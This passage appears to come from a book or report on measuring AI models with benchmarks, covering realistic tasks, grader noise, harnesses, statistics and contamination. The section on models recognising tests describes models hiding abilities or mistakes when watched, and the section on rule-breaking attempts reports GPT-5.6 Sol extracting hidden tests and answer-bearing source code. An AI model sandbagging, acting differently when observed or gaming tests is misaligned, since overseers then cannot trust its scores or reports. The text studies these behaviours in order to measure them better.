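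Several differences could explain the gap. The freelance projects took people longer on average, and many required video, audio or three-dimensional models, which the AI systems of 2025 had trouble producing and checking. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides. Because the benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, their scores can't show how much each difference contributed. People who saw only one of the benchmarks would have formed very different ideas of what AI could do at work in late 2025, depending on which one they saw.

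Scores on a single benchmark also depend on which criteria are counted and how they are combined. The strongest models on AA-Briefcase, those with an overall pass rate of at least 30%, met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. This suggests that finding and combining information accounts for some of the difficulty, although criteria that draw on many files may be harder for other reasons too. The success rate is much lower still when a model must meet every criterion, because a long rubric gives it more chances to fail, as the steps of a long word problem do.

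The choice of domains changes which model ranks first on GDPx. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports that GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) were excluded. Safety filters lower the Claude and GPT models' scores in those domains. SemiAnalysis thinks the ranking without them fits its own impressions better. Leaving out results produced by a filter makes sense when measuring what a model is able to do, but a biologist choosing a product would want them included because she will have to work with the filter.

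In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at the non-profit METR tried to quantify some of what makes real work harder. They rated their tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each one had. The properties include mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the model works, and a need to look for information. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

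Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict, by roughly eight percentage points for each extra messiness property. But their success rose over time about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. A benchmark of clean tasks may therefore overstate what models can do today but still show fairly well how fast they are improving. No task was rated above 8 out of 16, so the evidence doesn't show whether the same is true of the messiest jobs. The rating also counts all 16 properties equally, though some probably matter more than others.

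### What realism costs

Realistic items take longer to write and run, so there are fewer of them. A model that solves half of 1,000 school problems has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while one that solves half of 91 tasks has a margin of about ten. Even that margin is too small for AA-Briefcase, because its tasks come from only four projects, and a model that misunderstands one company's data may fail several of them. If results within a project have a correlation of just 0.1, the 91 tasks carry about as much information as 29 unrelated ones, and the margin grows to about 18 points.

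Running the tasks is also expensive. Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on AA-Briefcase, or over $2,800 for the whole set. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task on GDPx, which comes to about $10,600 for one attempt at all 206 tasks. A builder with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each.

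Realistic tasks are also harder to grade, because the quality of a report on police rifles is a matter of judgement, whereas a computer can mark a sum. SemiAnalysis objects that the experts who graded GDPval's public tasks agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Two managers can reasonably prefer different reports, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a model's score still depends partly on who grades it.

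A model can also fail a realistic task in more ways, which makes failures harder to interpret. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement. The two models with the best presentation scores, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked at their finished pages an average of 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks, so a badly laid-out slide from that model may reflect a failure to check its work rather than an inability to design slides. A researcher has to find out which it is before making a claim about design ability, even if an employer may not care.

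### Realistic items that mislead and artificial items that help

A realistic test item can still be a poor guide to real work. Professionals who turn their own work into test items will tend to pick projects they can share and whose materials fit in a folder, rather than a confidential negotiation or a job done mostly by phone. Transformer concludes from GDPval that models do well when all the context is laid out and less well in occupations that require inferring what isn't stated. That is plausible, but GDPval can't test it directly because its tasks supply the context. The conclusion comes from comparing occupations, which also differ in many other ways.

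GDPval also has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so its average doesn't reflect how many people do each job. To learn how much of the US economy's work AI models could do, a reader would have to reweight the results, as the bookkeeping firm did, and would still have no information about work that people do away from a computer.

Kan and colleagues say GDPx is meant to be the best measure of general agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools, but they chose its domains by where they expect AI to earn the most money. Results from those domains are weak support for a claim about general ability, though the choice is sensible for claims about the domains themselves. Tamindir adds that the 14 companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers. They have a commercial interest in showing that models still need more of it. This is a reason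 to ask how the companies chose the tasks and whether they discarded ones that models could already do, though it doesn't make the tasks unfair.

Every model scored zero on GDPx's law tasks. This is good evidence that models can't yet do most of this work, but the sample is probably too small to show that they can do none of it. GDPx has about 19 tasks per domain on average. If law has that many, a model that can do one in ten of all such tasks would still have about a 14% chance of scoring zero.

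Artificial items are often better for finding out why a model fails. Suppose the bookkeeping firm prepares two versions of each of 50 month-end jobs. In one, the prompt contains the six documents the model needs. In the other, the same six are among 300 files. Everything else stays the same, so a drop in score from the first version to the second shows how much worse the model does when it has to find the documents. If the score is low on both, the firm should check whether the model struggles with the bookkeeping itself. The comparison works even if neither version perfectly copies a shop's office.

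Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark builders to test separately for skills that the items require but aren't meant to measure, such as background knowledge, and to take the results into account. Builders can do the same for the ability to follow an awkward answer format, which 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review required. For most claims about professional work, a builder will want realistic items to estimate how well the model does the job and controlled items to explain the result.

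### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model treats a test item as it would treat the same task in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and had models judge how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the true test as more likely 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study scored 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts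 in which an AI system used tools to carry out a task than on ordinary chats. Models may therefore still recognize long, realistic tasks as tests.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. If it does, the effect depends on the claim being tested. The model might check its work more carefully than in ordinary use or look for whatever the grader rewards, and either would make its score too high. It might also hide an ability if its training had taught it that showing the ability leads to restrictions, which would make the score too low. Noticing a test can't give a model an ability it lacks, such as knowing how to reconcile two accounts. Claims about conduct, such as whether a model follows its instructions or reports its own mistakes, are the most exposed, because a model that normally hides its mistakes could stop doing so when it notices a test.

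A benchmark builder can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks with and without obvious signs of one, such as placeholder names, numbered tasks and marking instructions. If the results differ, the score from the more natural version is probably the better guide to ordinary use. If they don't, the model may behave the same way in both settings, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. To tell which, the builder needs records of how the model behaves in real work, or a trial with real users.

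## Scoring answers and running the test

A model can get a misleading score even on well-chosen, realistic items. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct answer, how to extract the model's answer from its text, which software to run the model in and how many times to run it. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Answer keys and tests

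Answer keys contain mistakes, which are hard to catch in very difficult problems because few people can check the answers. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and some would take a specialist several days. A notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. The old scores were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but understated how many problems the models could solve.

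In coding benchmarks, automated tests take the place of an answer key. SWE-bench uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It doesn't see the tests. Some of them check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

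By early 2026 progress on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether this was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the problems, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of these 138 problems.

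In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too strict. One problem requires a program to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three faults.

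OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 percentage points.

An audit of problems that models fail will also miss most wrong solutions that pass because the tests are too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by writing extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about one in five of the 30 leading systems' previously passing solutions. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. *UTBoost* (2025) had already found 169 wrong solutions that passed, and correcting their scores changed 24.4% of the rankings. Added tests can also be too strict, so 62.2% may be too low. Maintainers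 may still reject code that passes good tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July after a second audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because nobody examined the other 445 as closely.

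The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so that model must have passed more than 50 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or the original code may have been in its training data.

A scoring rule can also reward a model for doing nothing. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, some airline customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to. The agent should refuse, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. The scoring program checks only the database on these tasks, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops without replying to anyone scores 38% on the airline tasks. A benchmark builder can easily catch this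 by running such an agent before testing any real model.

### Parsing

Before a program can compare an answer with the key, it usually has to find that answer in the model's text, a step called parsing. Exact match, the most common scoring method, depends on parsing, and Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. A model that answers the GSM8K soda problem with "eleven" is right, but a parser that looks for digits will mark it wrong. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* mentions such over-strict patterns, along with bugs in the programs that run the tests. FrontierMath requires each answer to be a Python function that has no comments and finishes within 30 seconds, so a model could solve a problem and still lose the point.

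Evaluators can easily find parsing errors by counting the responses in which the parser found no answer, comparing that count across models, and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong. Bean and colleagues also suggest letting a model retry when it gets the format wrong, which separates trouble with the format from trouble with the task.

### Human and model graders

A parser can't score a consultant's report, so benchmarks of such work need human or model graders. Bean and colleagues found that 13.0% of benchmarks used human ratings and 17.1% used language models as graders. Human experts are expensive and often disagree, as they did in GDPval. Model graders are cheaper, but they also make mistakes.

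A grader's mistakes can distort a comparison even when they don't favour either model. Suppose a grader judges both good and bad work correctly 90% of the time. If model A does 80% of tasks properly, the grader will pass 74% of its work (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If model B does 60% properly, the grader will pass 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the grader is more lenient with A's style of writing, it can create a gap between models that are equally good.

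Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. He had three models judge whether 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance (a measure of uncertainty) in the average score. Disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the graders' instructions for less than 0.5%. In this study and one on political content, the usual error estimates, which ignore such differences, were 53% to 70% too small.

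Adding more items doesn't solve this problem. In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(graders)/M,

where N is the number of items and M the number of graders. With one grader, the second term stays the same however large N becomes. Messing estimates that using three graders and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But three graders can share a bias, so someone still has to compare their verdicts with those of human experts, separately for each model under test.

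The grader's instructions may matter more in other tests. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models grade other models' use of tools, found that changing the format of the grader's prompt moved scores by more than five points for one pairing of grader and model. The size of the effect varied between pairings, and on hard queries its direction did too. A published score should therefore come with the grader's name, version and full prompt.

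### The harness and access to the model

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time and text. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

The effect can be larger still. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and one they wrote themselves. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview nearly tied in R2E-Gym, at 34.9% and 34.4%, but scored 63.5% and 31.4% in the other harness. DeepSWE-preview had trained with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. However, Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points lower in R2E-Gym than in the other harness, which suggests that R2E-Gym doesn't suit that model.

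Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. Results from these two setups shouldn't go in the same column of a table. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score too. Many firms offer the same open models over the internet, and Epoch tested several of these services on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows the open model GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Guessing would give 25%. Some providers cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests because of traffic limits. To show the effect of providers, Epoch counted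 requests that kept failing as wrong answers, though it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who doesn't check the logs for empty and cut-off answers could blame the model for the provider's errors.

Settings matter less on simple tests with a reliable connection to the model. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. Epoch also compared its own GPQA scores for leading models with those the developers report and found no significant differences.

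Technical trouble can also remove items from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model's score on the full set could vary by as much as 4.6 points, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it would have solved.

### How many items and how many runs

A model's score depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty. If the model solves a share *p* of *n* independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

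√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that solves 80% of 500 items, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 3.5 points either way.

Suppose a second model scores 77%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the two models answered different sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. But when both answer the same 500 items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them item by item. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

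Say that 55 items were solved only by the first model and 40 only by the second. Each of the 55 counts as +1, each of the 40 as −1, and the remaining 405 as 0. The average is 15/500, or 3 points. Its standard error is

√((95/500 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points. It includes zero, so the test hasn't established that the first model is better. If the models had disagreed on fewer items, with 30 solved only by the first and 15 only by the second, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the same 3-point lead would be significant.

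Developers rarely publish results for each item, so a reader often can't do this calculation. Wang (2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on most benchmarks with one attempt per item, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader can therefore use one model's standard error as an estimate. In the example, it is 1.8 points and the paired standard error is 1.9.

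Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, and each comparison had the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about two pairs would appear to differ. Leaderboards with dozens of models therefore need a stricter threshold.

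These formulas assume that items are independent, meaning that once we know a model's overall level, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. The assumption fails when items share a text, a project or a data file, as the tasks in AA-Briefcase do. The benchmark DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correct standard error for one model's DROP score was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives.

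If every group has *m* items and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Suppose the 500 items in the example came from 50 documents, ten from each, and the differences between the two models had a correlation of 0.1 within a document. The standard error would grow by a factor of about 1.4, from 1.9 points to 2.7. Using SWE-bench Verified to draw conclusions about other software requires a similar correction, because all its problems come from 12 projects.

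Scores also change when the same model attempts the same items again. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't help. Small differences in how computers process the model can still change a word early in an attempt, which can lead to a different solution. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

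An average over runs hides how consistent a model is. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Evaluators therefore also report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is relevant to a programmer who can check five solutions and keep one that works, while the 15.5% is more relevant to a firm that lets the model work unsupervised.

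Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model answering the same item differently each time. Miller gives an example in which the model's chances of answering the items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each item twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers is usually the larger source of uncertainty. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, a paired comparison can typically detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 8 points. Averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

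### Attempts that break the rules

Some models pass a test by exploiting a fault in it, and the evaluator has to decide how to score those attempts. This decision determined the result when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR reports its results as time horizons. It gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to many hours, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working.

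METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

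| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The standard rule suits a claim about what the model achieves without cheating. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding faults in METR's tests, which doesn't help someone who needs working software.

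Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The suite had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

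An evaluator can avoid some of this trouble by setting the rule for cheating before the test and stating in each task what the model may do. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. If a model still finds a loophole, the best remedy is to close it and rerun the task.

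## Checking for leaked items and shortcuts

A model can also score higher than its ability warrants without breaking any rules. It may have seen the items in training, trained on thousands of similar ones, or learned to use a cue that reveals the answer. An evaluator needs a different check for each.

| What may have raised the score | Example for GSM8K | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the items | The soda problem and its answer were in the training data | Write fresh items of the same difficulty and compare the scores |
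| Practice on the task | The training data included thousands of other short word problems with solutions | Give every model the same practice, then compare them |
| Cues unrelated to the capability | Problems that contain the word "left" usually call for subtraction | Change features that shouldn't matter and see whether the score holds (a perturbation test) |

Nwadike and colleagues call the first of these "test data contamination" and use "task contamination" for cases where the training data included a benchmark's own practice examples. New test items can't reveal practice, because a model that has trained on many school word problems will do well on new ones too. Practice matters less if the claim is only about familiar kinds of problem.

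### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find leaked items is to search the training data, which usually only the developer can do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for identical text misses paraphrased items, and that items can also reach a model through datasets other people derived from a benchmark. A team that starts from another company's model usually can't search that company's training data. Outsiders therefore have to look for signs of exposure in the model's answers.

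### Fresh items: GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for such signs by creating GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, the team dropped more problems to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

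The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, so the team checked this in several ways. Fourteen people who hadn't written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Other people, asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two models with training data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because such models solve few problems in either.

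The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some had partly memorised the problems. But exposure to those problems didn't account for all of their ability, since Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k and still solved more than half of the new problems.

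The leading models' developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough that exposure no longer affected their scores. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can score equally well on old and fresh items even though the old ones leaked.

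### Interpreting a gap

Suppose a model scores 92% on 1,000 public items and 84% on 500 fresh ones. By the usual formula, the standard errors are about 0.86 and 1.64 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.86² + 1.64²), or about 1.85 points. The 8-point gap is about 4.3 standard errors, which would almost never arise by chance.

If a model scores 92% on the public items and 84% on fresh items that are no harder, a likely explanation is that it had already seen some of the public items. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how many leaked. If the model answers every leaked item correctly and 84% of the rest, half of the public items leaked, because 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 84 = 92.

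But the fresh items may be harder. To check this, the evaluator could test an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared. If it scores 70% on the public items and 62% on the fresh ones, difficulty alone could explain the newer model's gap. If it scores 70% on both, exposure becomes a more likely explanation, though items equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one. The evaluator should also check the fresh answer key, because people have had less time to find its mistakes.

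A much larger gap can be just as hard to interpret. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites results from SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. The gap could be a sign of extensive contamination, as Fodor argues, but the two scores alone don't show whether the new questions were as difficult as the public ones.

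### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training on the test task isn't cheating, but makes comparisons unfair when some models have had much more of it than others. They propose training every model further on the same examples of the task before testing it. When they did this, much of the advantage that newer models had over older ones built with similar computing power disappeared.

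Suppose an older model scores 50% on a multiple-choice test and a newer one scores 65%. After both train on the same 10,000 practice questions, they score 66% and 68%. The lead shrinks from 15 points to 2, so most of it probably came from the newer model's greater familiarity with such questions.

The adjusted scores describe how well the models do after equal practice, but the original scores are more useful to a buyer who will use the models as they are. Practice can also teach the capability itself, as when a pupil learns arithmetic from word problems. And the method requires access to each model's training, which companies often don't offer for their best models.

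An evaluator can check whether practice improved a broader ability by testing the model on a different kind of task that requires the same ability. Fodor describes experiments in which training on the practice portions of some reading and question-answering benchmarks doubled models' scores, while training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others. He compares this to coaching for intelligence tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks.

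### Altered items: GSM-Symbolic

In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes something about an item that shouldn't affect whether the model can solve it, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Fodor reports a study in which reordering the options changed accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points.

The evaluator can also change something that should affect the answer. In the lily pad puzzle, for example, the patch could grow by the same area every day instead of doubling. If it started from nothing and covered the lake on day 48, it would cover half on day 24. A model that still answers 47 has probably recognised the old puzzle and missed the change.

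Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the first kind of test to GSM8K. They turned 100 of its problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

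In a second test, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to problems that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

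The evidence from the altered names and numbers is weaker than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. They were struck by how much each model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 problems, but Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of this variation could be chance. A model that solves 80% of such problems will often score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a set of 100. When Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's results on the original problems and the variants, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed weak evidence of a decline.

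The variants also use larger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would get all of that problem's arithmetic right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic, but the estimate comes from a single template.

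*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the original models and confirmed that the variants as a whole contain larger numbers. After accounting for the template that each original problem shares with its 50 variants, it found a significant change in eight of the 20 models. In four of those eight, the change was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the larger numbers. Only two models seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data.

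With only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points would be hard to detect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a model had no drop. Arithmetic mistakes count against a claim that the model solves word problems reliably, but they are poor evidence that it can't work out which steps a problem needs.

The statistical objections don't apply to GSM-NoOp. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed those results, every model did significantly worse than on the original problems.

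### What newer models do

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, describes a March 2026 rerun of the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems. Scores fell almost exactly as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

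The testers then asked another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each of the 945 clauses was irrelevant, and it approved only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change his total. Another gave last month's price for an item without making clear which price to use. On the 117 approved problems, the three models scored 0 to 2 points below their normal level, and none of the differences was significant. When Claude Opus judged the clauses instead, it approved 36%, and the drops were again too small to distinguish from zero.

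The rerun used the same version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, and that model also had almost no trouble with the approved problems. Its improvement therefore can't be due to progress in models since 2024. Much of its earlier failure may have been due to ambiguous questions, but this remains a guess because nobody outside Apple can check the original problems. The 117 approved problems may also be unusually easy, and a drop of a few points could go unnoticed in such a small set.

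For these three models, the weakness has largely disappeared where the extra information clearly doesn't matter. It persists where the information might matter, because the models still tend to use every number given. A good assistant might ask which price applies, but the scoring rule used only the last number in the response. The rerun included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

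In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 60% had appeared in 2025. Models often did worse when a new, harder benchmark replaced an old one. Deveci and Ataman point out that the new items may be more difficult, or that contamination may have inflated the old scores. Telling these explanations apart would require fresh items that match the old ones in difficulty.

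### A model that learned how the problems were made

Even if no items have leaked, a model can score almost perfectly by using patterns that come from how the items were made. Honghua Zhang and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023) by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them.

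The researchers produced puzzles in two ways. One was to pick facts and rules at random and then work out the answer. The other was to decide first which statements would be true and then pick facts and rules to fit. Both methods draw on the same range of puzzles, and according to Fodor, a person couldn't see any overall difference between the results. BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles produced the same way as its training puzzles. It did much worse on puzzles produced the other way, and was close to guessing on the harder ones.

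BERT had learned statistical patterns that correlated with the right answers in its training puzzles. One such pattern is that randomly generated puzzles with more rules more often have the answer "yes", because adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. A model can therefore beat chance by counting rules without applying any of them. Counting may no longer help if someone chooses the rules to fit answers picked in advance.

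The puzzles in the first test were new, so BERT hadn't memorised them. An evaluator who ran only that test would have concluded that BERT could do logical deduction. A test set is more informative if it comes from a different source than the training set, such as another team of writers or another program. Fodor draws a far broader conclusion from the experiment, but it involved one small model that learned the task from puzzles of this kind, so it can't show that today's much larger models use the same kind of shortcut.

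### When the fault is in the test
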